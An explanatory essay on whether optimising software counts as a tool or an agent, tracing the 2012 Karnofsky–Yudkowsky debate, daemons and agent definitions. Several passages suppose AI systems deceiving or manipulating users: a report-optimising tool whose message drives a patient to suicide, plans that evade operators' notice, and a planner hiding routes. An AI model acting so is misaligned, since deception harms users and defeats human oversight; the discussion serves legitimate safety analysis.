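# When optimising software becomes an agent: the gradient from tools to independent agents

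## The question and six programs to test it on

In computing, a tool is software that computes an answer and leaves a person to decide whether to act on it. An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them over time in a way that serves a goal. A pocket calculator is a tool and a person running an errand is an agent, but much software falls between the two. Some of it runs for months with nobody watching, and some of it is an optimiser, meaning it searches among many candidate solutions for one that scores well. People who build and study such software disagree about which of these features, if any, makes a program an agent. The disagreement matters in practice because people can check a tool's answer before acting on it, but often see an agent's action only afterwards.

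### The 2012 exchange

One version of the question came from an argument about a charity. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends some of them to donors. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to look at the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the dangers of future artificial intelligence. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He published the piece on May 11 on LessWrong, a discussion site where the institute's supporters and critics were likely to see it.

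As Karnofsky understood the institute's view, a machine vastly more intelligent than humans would probably have a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, and would reshape the world to maximise that number. Its designers therefore had to get the function right before switching it on. Karnofsky objected that this assumed the machine would be an agent. Engineers could instead build advanced AI as a tool, which would work out the best action and report it rather than carry it out as an agent would. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, and he thought practically all existing software could run this way.

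Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft and thought the tool argument mistaken, but he granted that the institute had never answered it clearly in writing. Answers soon came, and the follow-ups linked under Karnofsky's post include "Tools versus agents", from May 16, and "Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'", which the institute's researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published on June 12. Later ones include "Tools want to become agents", from 2014, and a 2023 post on whether anyone could yet evaluate the prediction.

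In the comments, one reader imagined telling a superintelligent car to get to Albany as fast as possible, and the car sending other drivers emotionally manipulative emails so that they stayed at home. Another replied that such a car was already in agent mode, because a tool presents a plan and takes no action. On this view, every tool is basically a question-answering system.

A commenter who worked as a system administrator, keeping an organisation's computers running, wrote that automating a job usually began with a program that answered a question. Once the program did that reliably, the administrator gave it the power to act with as little human input as possible, often as a daemon. (A daemon is a program that runs in the background and acts without anyone asking each time, by rules that someone else fixed.) The commenter called this movement from question-answerer to tool to agent "a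 natural progression just in process automation".

Suppose a server's disk keeps filling up, and its administrator writes a script that lists the largest old log files. After a few weeks of sensible lists, the administrator changes the script so that it deletes those files whenever someone runs it. A month later, the script runs automatically every hour. By Karnofsky's definition, only the first version is a tool, because the later two delete files themselves, but all three use the same calculation to choose the files. Karnofsky did allow for a smaller shift of this kind. If a tool proposed ways of gathering more data, people could let it skip human review of particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

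Another reader doubted that such scripts were agents in the sense that matters for AI, because they do not build a model of the world and improve it. The administrator largely agreed, saying that the scripts read some settings from their surroundings but the model of the world stayed in the administrator's head, which kept the scripts predictable. The administrator called self-improvement "an entirely different thing" and could not see anyone in the job wanting it; people would run such improvements themselves, one at a time. A different reader pointed out that the progression does not happen without human intervention. That is true of the disk script, where a person made every change. This counts against the idea that tools become agents by themselves, but it offers little support for safety plans that depend on people leaving their tools unchanged.

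### The claim about new optimisations

In a separate comment, the administrator wrote more generally that the difference between tools and agents was "a gradient, not entirely discrete". The administrator gave the example of the programming language C, which programmers once regarded as high-level, or far removed from the machine's own instructions, and now treat as little more than a portable way of writing those instructions. The administrator also claimed that "the optimisation of thinking up new optimisations" would be a "necessary (though not sufficient, I think)" difference between a daemon and an independent agent.

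To a programmer, an optimisation is a change that makes a program do the same job faster or with less memory. A daemon may contain many optimisations, all put there by its programmers. The commenter meant software that finds further optimisations itself. The commenter didn't define "independent agent", but the contrast with a daemon suggests an agent that also decides for itself some of what others decide for a daemon, such as its subgoals, its methods, or when to stop.

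The claim is that every independent agent must invent optimisations, though it may need to meet other conditions too. A single independent agent that never invented one would refute the claim. An inventive program that nobody would call an agent is consistent with it, and Karnofsky had already imagined something close to that: a tool that goes through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement and becomes another tool.

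Calling the difference a gradient is in some tension with naming a necessary condition, because a necessary condition draws a line. The two are compatible if thinking up optimisations is itself a matter of degree, which seems plausible. Choosing among ten known improvements is less inventive than combining them in an order nobody has tried, which is less inventive than finding an eleventh.

The commenter expected that compiler writers had already done a good deal of work on the subject, but was uneasy about lossy optimisations, which save time or space by giving up a little accuracy. An MP3 file, for example, discards sound that most listeners will not miss. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what people can hear, and the commenter said it took ten years of listening tests before MP3 encoders were any good. A system administrator would not be entirely comfortable with tools making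 that judgement unsupervised.

One reply rejected the whole approach because its writer thought the distinction had more to do with goals than with abilities. In the reply's account, the agent that people on LessWrong worried about had a utility function defined over the real world, so it would want an accurate picture of that world and would try to affect it even from inside a sealed box. Existing software had no such goal. One part set up a mathematical problem, another part solved it, and the solution then either went to a person or took effect directly. If that is right, a program could keep inventing optimisations and be no closer to an independent agent, because it would still lack a goal about anything outside the mathematics. The administrator had allowed for this by describing the condition as "not sufficient". The two positions differ on an agent that has a goal about the world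 but cannot invent optimisations, which the reply would count as an agent and the administrator's condition would exclude from the independent ones.

### Six programs

The people in the thread argued from software they knew: route planners, background scripts, compilers and trading programs. Those four make good test cases, as do a thermostat, which is simpler than any of them, and a coding agent, which nobody had in 2012.

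**A thermostat.** Suppose someone sets a digital thermostat to 20 degrees. Its program switches the boiler on when the sensor reads below 19.5 and off when it reads above 20.5. Between those readings it leaves the boiler as it is, so that the boiler does not switch on and off every few seconds. This is a feedback loop, because the heating changes the room's temperature, which then determines what the heating does next. The switching rule is a very simple policy, meaning a rule for choosing a system's next action from what it has observed so far. The manufacturer wrote the policy and the occupant picked the temperature, so the thermostat controls only when the boiler runs.

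**A route planner.** As Karnofsky described it, Google Maps scores possible routes on factors such as length and expected traffic, then shows the user the best-scoring one. The scoring rule is an objective function, which gives each candidate a number so that a program can compare them. Going through candidates to find a good one is called search. A well-designed search doesn't need to examine every candidate, because it can drop a partial route that is already slower than a complete one.

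A planner might score each route by adding its driving time in minutes to *w* times its toll in dollars, where *w* is the number of minutes that saving a dollar is worth, and choose the route with the lowest score. Suppose a toll road takes 42 minutes and costs $6, and a free road takes 47 minutes. The planner chooses the toll road when *w* is 0.5, because it scores 45, but chooses the free road when *w* is 1, because the toll road then scores 48. The engineers who wrote the formula and whoever set *w* have therefore greatly influenced the answer before the search begins. The traveller supplies the destination, can change the settings and search again, and decides whether to drive the route.

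**A nightly backup daemon.** This program runs unattended at two each morning. It compares the files on a server with the previous night's copies, copies whatever has changed to another machine, and deletes copies more than 30 days old. The administrator chose the hour, the folders and the 30 days. The daemon works out which files meet those rules and acts without anyone approving the list. If an important file becomes corrupted and nobody notices for a month, the daemon will delete the last good copy.

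**An optimising compiler.** A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into instructions that a processor can execute. An optimising compiler also rewrites the program as it translates. If the source multiplies 60 by 60 by 24 to get the number of seconds in a day, the compiler substitutes 86,400, so the finished program doesn't have to do the multiplication. It removes calculations whose results nothing uses, and it moves a calculation out of a loop if the answer is the same every time round. Compiler engineers devised these transformations and the conditions under which each is safe. The most important condition is that the finished program must still behave as the source code requires. The programmer chooses how much optimisation to ask for, usually with a single setting. The compiler then determines which transformations to apply at each of what may be many thousands of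 places, and few programmers read the result.

**A high-frequency trading program.** The administrator cited these programs as proof that a "daemon-like automated tool" could do things many people regard as harmful. Such a program reads market prices, estimates where they are about to move, and places or cancels orders within a fraction of a second. The Week's *A healthy side effect of high-frequency trading?* described people apparently spending a lot of money to bring information to the market one millisecond sooner. Orders go out too quickly for a trader to check each one first. The trading firm chooses the strategy, how much money to risk and the limits at which trading must stop. Within those limits, the program determines what to buy or sell, when and at what price, and its orders become part of the market data it reads next.

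**A language-model coding agent.** A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Engineers set its many internal numbers by training it on very large amounts of writing. On its own it can only produce text. Developers turn it into a coding agent by putting it inside an agent loop, a program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next action, carries it out and returns the result to the model. Philip Jama, writing on a personal website, describes the cycle as observing the current state, reasoning about what to do next, acting, and observing the result.

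When a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests, the model might first output a request to open a particular file. The surrounding program opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input. The next output may be a change to three lines, and the one after that a command to run the test again. If the test still fails, the error message goes back to the model and the loop continues. The user has set the task, and the developers have written the loop, the list of actions it will carry out and perhaps a limit on the number of rounds. The model's outputs determine which file to open, what to change in it and when to report that the work is finished. The model is therefore the policy, as the switching rule is in the thermostat. The thermostat's manufacturer can point to the line of code that turns on the boiler, but no engineer wrote a line telling the coding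 agent to open that file.

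## Tools, which answer and leave the action to a person

Karnofsky defined a tool and an agent as programs that both use an existing data set D to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would also give high values of P. The LessWrong thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* contains his full wording.

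P can be anything a program can score, such as the length of a journey or the chance that an answer is right. D is fixed. If more data would help, the tool reports what to collect and why, though its programmers may also let it collect some data itself through a few simple actions they consider safe, such as querying Google's servers. Karnofsky's example of a program that can run as either a tool or an agent was Watson, IBM's question-answering system. When Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it spoke its best answer, which he counted as agent mode. In tool mode, it could display its top candidates with a score beside each.

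### The pseudocode, line by line

Karnofsky had already written the idea out as code a year earlier. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, began with a call and continued by email for about six weeks. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, thought the Singularity Institute's worries were well founded. Karnofsky first sent him a two-line program that computed a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, then printed it. A few days later he sent a longer version. With the names simplified, it looks like this:

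```
score = build_scoring_rule(request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    value = score(outcome)
    if value > best_value:
        best_value = value
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

Suppose a traveller asks for a quick route to the airport and would pay a dollar to save a minute. The first line turns that request into a scoring rule. The rule adds minutes and dollars, as in the earlier toll example, and puts a minus sign in front of the total so that a higher score is better. The loop then goes through the possible routes one at a time.

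| Route | Length | Current speed | Time | Toll | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 45 km | 90 km/h | 30 min | $6 | −36 |
| Ring road | 40 km | 75 km/h | 32 min | none | −32 |
| Through town | 24 km | 36 km/h | 40 min | none | −40 |

For each route, `predict` combines the length with the traffic data to get a time, and `score` turns the time and toll into a value. The motorway is scored first, so it becomes the best route so far. This assumes that `best_value` starts below any possible score, since the sketch gives it no starting number. The ring road then replaces the motorway, because −32 is greater than −36, and the town route does not replace the ring road. The last line reports the ring road. A good report also mentions that the motorway would save two minutes for $6, since a traveller about to miss a flight may well choose it instead.

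A programmer can turn this program into an agent by replacing only its last line with one that drives the car along the ring road.

Karnofsky meant these lines to describe a machine that could plan anything. `build_scoring_rule` would interpret a request as well as a person does. The data would be more than any human could process. `report` would work like the Google Maps display, breaking the plan into parts and showing what to expect at different times and under different assumptions. He thought only `predict` had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn chose `predict`.

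### The argument for tools

Karnofsky's argument has three premises:

1. In most or all modern software, choosing an action and executing it are separable steps, so programmers can replace the execution with a report.
2. A program that chooses and reports has no instruction to maximise anything, so it is a category error to describe it as wanting something.
3. A program that wants nothing has no reason to deceive the person reading its report.

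He concluded that a very capable AI could run as a tool, that it would be far safer that way than as an agent, and that people should expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

The premise about wanting holds even though the program searches for the action with the highest value, because it compares journeys and not the messages it might display. It could get more travellers onto the ring road by falsely announcing that the motorway had closed, but nothing in its code assigns a value to that message or searches for others like it. The program can still make ordinary errors, such as misreading the request and ranking a poor route first.

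Karnofsky also responded to the worry that a machine might do damage while working out its answer. He argued that to compare courses of action, a computer has to estimate what each would lead to without carrying any of them out, as people do when they think before acting. He still told Tallinn that such a tool would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, but the danger would then come from the users.

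Karnofsky gave his most detailed version in a comment under Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He proposed a program that would calculate the best policy for AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. The program would print the policy using a fixed procedure rather than a utility function. It would answer questions about the policy's effects and contain no code for carrying it out. People would study the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then implement the policy by other means. They would automate more of the work only after many successful rounds. He thought this would be better than trying to prove a design safe before anyone had a working system to experiment on.

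### How a few lines turn a tool into an agent

Tallinn accepted that choosing and executing could be separate, but drew the opposite conclusion. He asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to add a main loop that repeatedly used the predictor to maximise an explicit utility function. For the route planner, the loop would read the car's position and the latest traffic, run the planner, drive the first kilometre of the best route, and repeat until the car arrived. A programmer could add this loop without changing the planner.

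Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". He pointed out that a program that could only send data over the internet might achieve less than a person with money and a working body. He had also written that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless somebody connects it to one, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". It was hard, but many engineers have wanted to do it, and self-driving cars now plan routes and drive them.

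Language models have also been turned from tools into agents. A reader commenting on the 2023 post *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged both sides of the 2012 debate "fairly wrong", because AI had become more general than supporters of tools expected but was still "extremely non-agentic". Developers have since built coding agents. Their agent loop, like Tallinn's main loop, is a short program around a component that could otherwise have answered questions and stopped. Unlike Tallinn's, it has no explicit utility function, and the user's request and the model's training serve that purpose instead.

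So the separability premise is largely true, but it gives less protection than Karnofsky wanted. If programmers can easily take the execution step out, anyone with the code can easily put it back. Whether a planner is a tool then depends on both its code and what people have connected to its output.

Yudkowsky also disputed how much existing software works as a tool. He argued that people overestimate how common tool-like software is because they notice the software that talks to them. A computer doesn't ask for approval each time it moves something in memory. A car changes its fuel mixture and corrects a skid without first suggesting it to the driver, and factory robots do the work themselves instead of signalling to workers how to move their arms. These cases are evidence that software doesn't usually run as a tool, though they don't show that it couldn't. A thermostat could light a lamp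 when the boiler should be on and leave the occupant to switch the boiler on, but nobody would buy one, partly because involving the occupant would only add delay.

Separating the answer from the action is awkward with a coding agent for a different reason. The user can have the agent display each command and wait for approval, which makes it a tool at every step. But the model produces each command only after the earlier ones have returned their results, so the user never sees a complete plan to approve. Karnofsky's definition fits best when the program can work out the whole answer from data it already has.

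### The four unexplained parts

Yudkowsky's main objection was that the pseudocode looked harmless because its function names hid the difficult work. He listed four parts that nobody had explained: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, finding a plan, and explaining the plan to the user.

**Finding a plan.** The loop tries every possible action, which real planners can't do. A trip with 20 junctions and three choices at each has about 3.5 billion possible routes. Yudkowsky would have started from a standard method called A* ("A star"), which extends partial routes in order of their cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. A faster version, weighted A*, multiplies that estimate by a number greater than one. It examines fewer routes, but guarantees only that the cost of its answer is at most that number times the lowest possible cost. The routes in the airport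 example cost 36, 32 and 40. With a weight of 1.25, the limit is 1.25 times 32, or 40, so all three are within it. Which one the traveller sees may therefore depend on the details of the search as well as on the scoring rule. Yudkowsky expected this dependence to be much greater in a machine that can plan anything at all.

**Modelling the world.** Tallinn called the prediction function "a rug" that all the potential issues were swept under. He argued that if it could predict the result of any action, it would already have to contain a general intelligence. He suggested asking such a machine a very hard mathematical question and having its designer explain what would keep the computation from causing harmful side effects. Karnofsky replied that `predict` was just a formula applied to data, and that computers evaluate complicated formulas all the time without interfering in the world.

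Karnofsky's argument holds when someone has already written down the formula. Yudkowsky doubted that one formula would be enough, and used the Rubik's Cube to explain why. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in at most 20. People did this by studying the puzzle's mathematics and writing new software. To beat human planners in general, a machine would have to do similar research and make many choices about what to try next before it reached the reporting step.

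Even a program that only reports must contain a good deal of information about what its users value, because every action has countless effects and a report has to leave nearly all of them out. Yudkowsky imagined a plan to free up large amounts of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collections. Unless the program represents the fact that people value music, it may not list the loss as an effect. Reporting every changed file wouldn't help, because the loss would be hard to find among millions of changes that nobody cares about.

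Explaining the plan is the part of a tool's work that bears most directly on deception. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible move sequences, which nobody can read. A useful program therefore has to choose a shorter explanation, and to choose well it needs a standard for comparing explanations. Yudkowsky tried to state one precisely, proposing that an explanation should bring the user's beliefs about the relevant consequences closer to reality. A program that follows this standard predicts how the user will react to each possible message and chooses a message accordingly, so it is optimising over messages, which the route planner did not do.

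One of his examples, simplified from a reader's comment, shows how that could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program outputs a report, which it rates as 99.999% reliable, stating that there is no way and that the patient will soon die. The patient believes it and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the prediction of death has come true. Scoring the program on good outcomes instead of accurate predictions would create another problem, because a false statement might sometimes lead the patient to whatever the program scores as good.

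The example works only if the program scores a report by what happens after someone reads it. Karnofsky's loop doesn't do that, and he meant his fixed printing procedure to rule it out. A fixed procedure can explain a route by drawing a line on a map, but it is less clear that one can explain a complicated plan. Printing every step of a million-step plan would be faithful but useless, and a short summary needs some way of choosing what to include.

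Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents* (2012), thought that the ability to summarise plans was nearly the whole problem. If the standard is that people in the future will agree the summary was good, a plan that changes people's minds by force can meet it. Designers can't easily use the tool approach to find a better standard, because when they compared sample summaries, they couldn't tell which were accurate without understanding the plans themselves. He thought practice on small problems and occasional spot checks would help a little.

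Karnofsky replied that software developers had often faced the problem of making a program's calculations understandable, and had solved it by building interfaces and improving them. A printout of Google Maps' internal calculations would mean nothing to him, for example, but the route map shows him what the program predicts and roughly why. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps was far simpler than a brain. He pointed to the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films. It blended 107 algorithms, and he said it would be much harder to find out why it made its recommendations. Karnofsky guessed that the people who built it had good ways of finding out.

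By 2016 Karnofsky was less confident. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that deep learning, the training of large networks of adjustable numbers, seemed to make transparency extremely hard. He thought reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, might also make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. Karnofsky (2016) added in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the dangers. After getting to know the field better, he no longer believed they had strong reasons for being unconcerned.

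Language models raise a further doubt about the premise that a reporting program has no reason to deceive. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern says he regarded hidden planning inside a tool as mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents. GPT-3 was trained to predict text, much of it written by people with aims, some of whom were trying to persuade or mislead their readers. A model that predicts such writing well can also produce it. A program can therefore output manipulative text even when nobody gave it a parameter to maximise in the world, although this doesn't show that GPT-3 wanted anything.

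### Advice that changes what it predicts

Karnofsky's own example, a route planner, causes trouble when enough people use it. Gwern points out that route planners are meant to be followed, and when very many drivers follow one, its answers change the traffic. He notes that people regularly accuse Google Maps and Waze, another navigation app, of making driving worse in some places, especially Los Angeles. One way this can happen is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road slows everyone down because each driver picks the route that is fastest for them.

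Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city every morning by one of two routes. Each route has its own narrow bridge and wide road, with the bridge first on the northern route and last on the southern one. A wide road always takes 45 minutes, while a bridge takes one minute for every hundred cars using it. With 2,000 drivers on each route, a bridge takes 20 minutes and everyone's journey takes 65.

Now a planner finds a back street that takes almost no time to drive and connects the end of the first bridge to the start of the second. Based on today's traffic data, a driver who uses both bridges will need only 40 minutes, so the planner recommends this route to everyone. All 4,000 drivers follow the advice, so each bridge takes 40 minutes and the journey takes 80. Nobody can do better by going back to an old route, because a crowded bridge and a wide road take 85 minutes.

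The next morning, with fresh data, the planner correctly predicts 80 minutes, but the jam continues because it still recommends the back street, which is still the fastest way for any single driver. To get everyone back to 65 minutes, the planner would have to choose its advice based on how drivers as a group would respond, perhaps by leaving the back street off the map. That would hide a faster route from each driver, which is a mild form of the deception that Karnofsky said a tool had no reason to engage in. Here the reason would be to shorten the drivers' own commutes.

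Even without such a change, the planner is part of a feedback loop like the thermostat's. It reads traffic speeds and gives advice that changes where people drive, which changes the speeds it reads next. Whether that makes the planner an agent depends partly on whether an observer counts the drivers as part of the system. Unlike a boiler controlled by a thermostat, any driver can ignore the advice. But if nearly all of them follow it nearly every time, the effect on traffic is much the same as if the planner were steering the cars.

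### What approval adds when the person cannot check

A person's approval clearly adds something in the airport example, because the traveller knows about the flight and the scoring rule doesn't include it. What approval adds is less clear when the person can't understand the plan. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein predicted to cure cancer. Its users may not even be able to work out for themselves whether the protein will fold into the predicted shape. A commenter in the *Objection 2* thread joked about the same problem by giving Karnofsky's program the goal of peace on earth. The program finishes its calculation and displays "press Enter for achieving peace", and a person can technically approve the plan by pressing the key without understanding it.

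Requiring approval at least lets people stop a plan partway. Armstrong imagined a plan that begins by killing one named person after another. An agent could start on it by itself, but human operators carrying out a tool's plan would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop. A program that predicted this would give the plan a low score because it would fail. The same scoring favours harmful plans that people won't recognise in time or can't stop once they have begun. This all depends on the program predicting its users' reactions, which today's route planners have little need to do for a single driver.

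People also check less as their trust grows. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which human players compete with the help of computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the computer suggested moves and the human picked among them. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong move. Humans now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game. Drivers who follow satellite navigation may similarly lose their skill and, with it, their ability to notice a bad route. Economic pressure also favours removing a person who slows the process down.

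Some answers are easy to check even when the reasoning behind them is not. A laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells before anyone gives it to a patient. A programmer can run a coding agent's repair against tests that someone else wrote, without following how the model arrived at it. In these cases a person can approve the answer using evidence other than the program's own explanation. A driver choosing between the ring road and the motorway usually has no such evidence, and after the trip knows only how long the chosen route took.

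## Daemons and independent agents

A driver can look at a planner's route and refuse it, but a daemon acts on its answer before anyone sees it. Any protection against a bad answer therefore has to be in the rules people gave the daemon beforehand.

### How a daemon starts, waits and stops

Daemons are programs that run all the time and wait for requests, as Tom Van Vleck explains in *Glossary of Multics acronyms and terms*. The word is most common in Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux and macOS. Unix daemons often have names ending in "d", such as `sshd`, which lets people log in from other machines.

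When a Unix computer starts up, it launches a program traditionally called `init`, which then starts the daemons. A daemon has no window on the screen. It usually sleeps until something wakes it, such as a message from the network, a change in a device, or the clock. The scheduling daemon, `cron`, wakes every minute and compares the time with a table that people have written. One line of the table might be:

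```
0 2 * * * /usr/local/bin/backup
```

The first two entries mean minute 0 of hour 2, and the asterisks mean every day of the month, every month and every day of the week, so cron starts the program named at the end of the line at 2 a.m. each day. COMP15212 Wiki's *Daemons*, a page for computing students, also uses an early-morning backup as its example. It describes daemons as "not responsible to any user or user process", which is true of how the operating system keeps track of them, although an administrator is still responsible for what they do.

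The administrator stops a daemon by sending it a signal. The usual signal gives the program time to finish the file it is copying, and a stronger one makes the operating system end the program immediately. Many computers run a supervisor, which restarts any daemon that stops, because an unexpected stop is usually a crash. If the administrator ends a supervised daemon without changing the supervisor's settings, the daemon may be running again a second later.

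The name "daemon" comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where programmers in the early 1960s were building CTSS, a system that let many people share one computer. Jerome Saltzer, one of the people there, recalled that his colleague Michael Bailey proposed the word and quoted the Oxford English Dictionary to support its meaning and spelling. In *The Origin of the word Daemon* (Steinberg and Corbato, 2002), the newspaper trivia columnist Richard Steinberg asked Fernando Corbató, the group's leader, whether it stood for "Disk And Executive MONitor". Corbató had never heard that explanation. He said the group had been thinking of Maxwell's demon, which he called an "imaginary agent". Like the programs named after it, the demon works tirelessly by a rule that somebody else fixed. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined it working a tiny gate between two halves of a box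 of gas, letting fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other.

### From a typed command to a program that watches the disk

Suppose an administrator backs up a folder of company accounts by typing a copy command every evening. The administrator chooses which folder to copy and when, and reads any error messages. If a colleague is halfway through updating a file, the administrator can wait ten minutes.

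After a few weeks, the administrator puts the command in a script and adds a line to cron's table, and so no longer decides each time whether to start it. Cron will start the script at two in the morning even if someone is working late on the accounts or the backup disk is full, unless the administrator has thought to add a check for these conditions.

Later still, the administrator replaces the script with a daemon that watches the folder and copies any file that has changed and then stayed the same for five minutes. This hands the daemon the decision about which events call for a copy. It may copy nothing on a Sunday and forty files on the last day of the tax year. The administrator wrote the five-minute rule, but can't predict what the daemon will do on a given day without knowing what the accounts staff will do.

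CTSS programmers planned something similar. In *A CTSS Secondary Storage Back-up and File Retrieval Scheme*, Bailey and Daley (1964) proposed that the system should copy each user's new files to tape, in duplicate, usually some time after the user logged out. Waiting reduced the amount of copying, but the system had to copy everyone's new files before it could log them all out automatically, and a large backlog would make that slow. They wanted two modes of copying to balance these aims. They also wanted to guarantee backups a percentage of the computer's time, which staff could adjust. At the end of each day, copying would stop until an operator had mounted fresh tapes. Multics, the system that followed CTSS, let users force a backup of a particular piece of data without waiting for the automatic one, according to one of its manuals.

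In all these versions, people decide what is worth keeping and for how long. But the watching daemon responds to its surroundings, which some writers consider most of what makes something an agent.

### Franklin and Graesser's definition

By the mid-1990s companies were selling many kinds of software as "agents", and researchers had proposed at least ten definitions. One of the best known came from the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who called anything an agent if one can view it as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that this covers every program if input counts as perceiving and output counts as acting. They proposed a definition of an autonomous agent with more conditions:

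- The system is in an environment and is part of it. The environment can be a room, a file system or a network. A robot whose only sensor is a camera is not an agent in the dark.
- It senses that environment itself, so nobody has to feed it input.
- It acts on the environment, so nobody has to interpret its output or put it to use.
- It does these things over time, instead of running once and then waiting for someone to call it again.
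- It pursues its own agenda. A goal that a designer built in is enough.
- Its actions affect what it senses later.

Their main example of an ordinary program is one that calculates a company's payroll. It reads the hours people worked and produces their pay, but this output does not normally change what it reads next time, so it fails the last condition. It also fails the condition about acting over time, because it runs once and then goes "into a coma" until someone starts it again. They asked, while discussing someone else's definition, whether a payroll program would count as an agent if it started itself on a certain day of the month. It would still fail their own definition, because starting itself does not make its output affect its later input.

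A spell checker that someone runs on a finished document fails to qualify as an agent for the same reasons. Franklin and Graesser thought that one that corrected mistakes as someone typed "might well be an agent". It keeps running, and each correction changes the text it reads next. Yet both spell checkers could use the same dictionary and the same method of finding the nearest word. They differ in how a programmer has connected the calculation to the world, as in Karnofsky's pseudocode, where replacing the last line turned a tool into an agent.

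Most of the six test programs are easy to sort. The compiler fails because it runs once per request and does not usually read its own output. The route planner fails because a driver has to act on its answer, even if thousands of drivers follow its routes and so change the traffic data it reads. The trading program passes because its orders become part of the market data. The coding agent passes only during a task, when each edit changes the files and test results that go back to the model.

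The nightly backup is harder to classify. The copies it makes one night affect what it does the next, because it compares the files with them, so it meets the condition that the payroll program doesn't. But if cron starts it, the backup program itself runs for a few minutes and ends. Only cron and the backup program together keep running. Franklin and Graesser counted a similar program, Sumpy, as an agent. It moved through a Unix file system, compressing and backing up files, and went to sleep when the computer was busy. They even counted the parts that did each of these jobs as separate agents.

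### What it costs to let the thermostat in

A thermostat also meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. It senses the temperature, switches the boiler on and off, keeps doing so for years, and changes the temperature it will sense next. Its agenda came from its manufacturer and the occupant, but the definition allows that. Franklin and Graesser accepted this, remarking that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes.

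One drawback is that the condition about an agenda now excludes very little. If a goal can come entirely from a designer, almost any device built to keep something steady has one. The float valve in a toilet tank counts as an agent, because it senses the water level, shuts off the water when the tank is full, and so affects the level it will sense next. The definition now covers roughly any feedback loop that somebody built for a purpose and left running.

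Franklin and Graesser's account is also inconsistent. They listed nine properties for sorting agents into kinds and wrote that every agent has the first four: reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and continuously running. But they explained "goal-oriented" as not simply acting in response to the environment, and a thermostat only responds to its environment. So either the thermostat isn't an agent or some agents aren't goal-oriented in this sense.

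They conceded that the class was too large to be useful by itself, and proposed narrowing it by adding properties such as learning, mobility or unscripted actions. That is a reasonable repair, but most of the useful distinctions then come from the added properties. If a program is an agent in their sense, we know that it runs by itself in a loop, which is worth knowing about a daemon, but we don't know how much it decides for itself.

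Russell and Norvig avoided the difficulty by describing the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". On that view, people should call a system an agent when doing so helps them understand it. This rarely helps with a thermostat, because its switching rule is shorter than any description of its goals. Other researchers have tried to replace this judgement with tests that a computer can run.

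### Five kinds of independence

In a survey of software agents, Hyacinth Nwana of BT Labs complained that on a loose definition "any old software" could count as an agent. Nwana quoted the researcher Leonard Foner, who had written in 1993 that most commercial agents were "barely autonomous, unless a regularly-scheduled batch job counts". A nightly backup is such a job, and whether it counts as autonomous depends on which of at least five kinds of independence someone means.

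A program may act without a prompt, as every daemon does. It may choose its methods, meaning how to carry out a step. It may choose its subgoals, the intermediate results to aim for. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a slow website faster. Finding out which page is slowest is a subgoal, and timing every page or reading the server's records are two methods of reaching it. The six programs differ in these respects:

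| Program | Acts without a prompt | Chooses methods | Chooses subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Route planner | No | No | No |
| Backup daemon | Yes | No | No |
| Compiler | No | From a fixed list | No |
| Trading program | Yes | Within the firm's strategy | Hardly |
| Coding agent | After the first request | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat acts without a prompt far more often than the coding agent, which may sit idle until someone gives it a task. But the coding agent decides much more once it has started. A single scale from tool to independent agent would have to treat one of these differences as more important than the other.

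A program might also have goals that nobody assigned to it. Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno built a formal framework around the difference between assigned goals and a program's own. *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency* (Barnard and Simon, 2003) reports that, in this framework, agents differ from mere objects in having goals. Luck and d'Inverno reserved the term "autonomous agent" for an agent that generates its own goals, while other agents only serve goals they have received. By this standard, the thermostat can be an agent but not an autonomous one, whereas under Franklin and Graesser's definition it is both.

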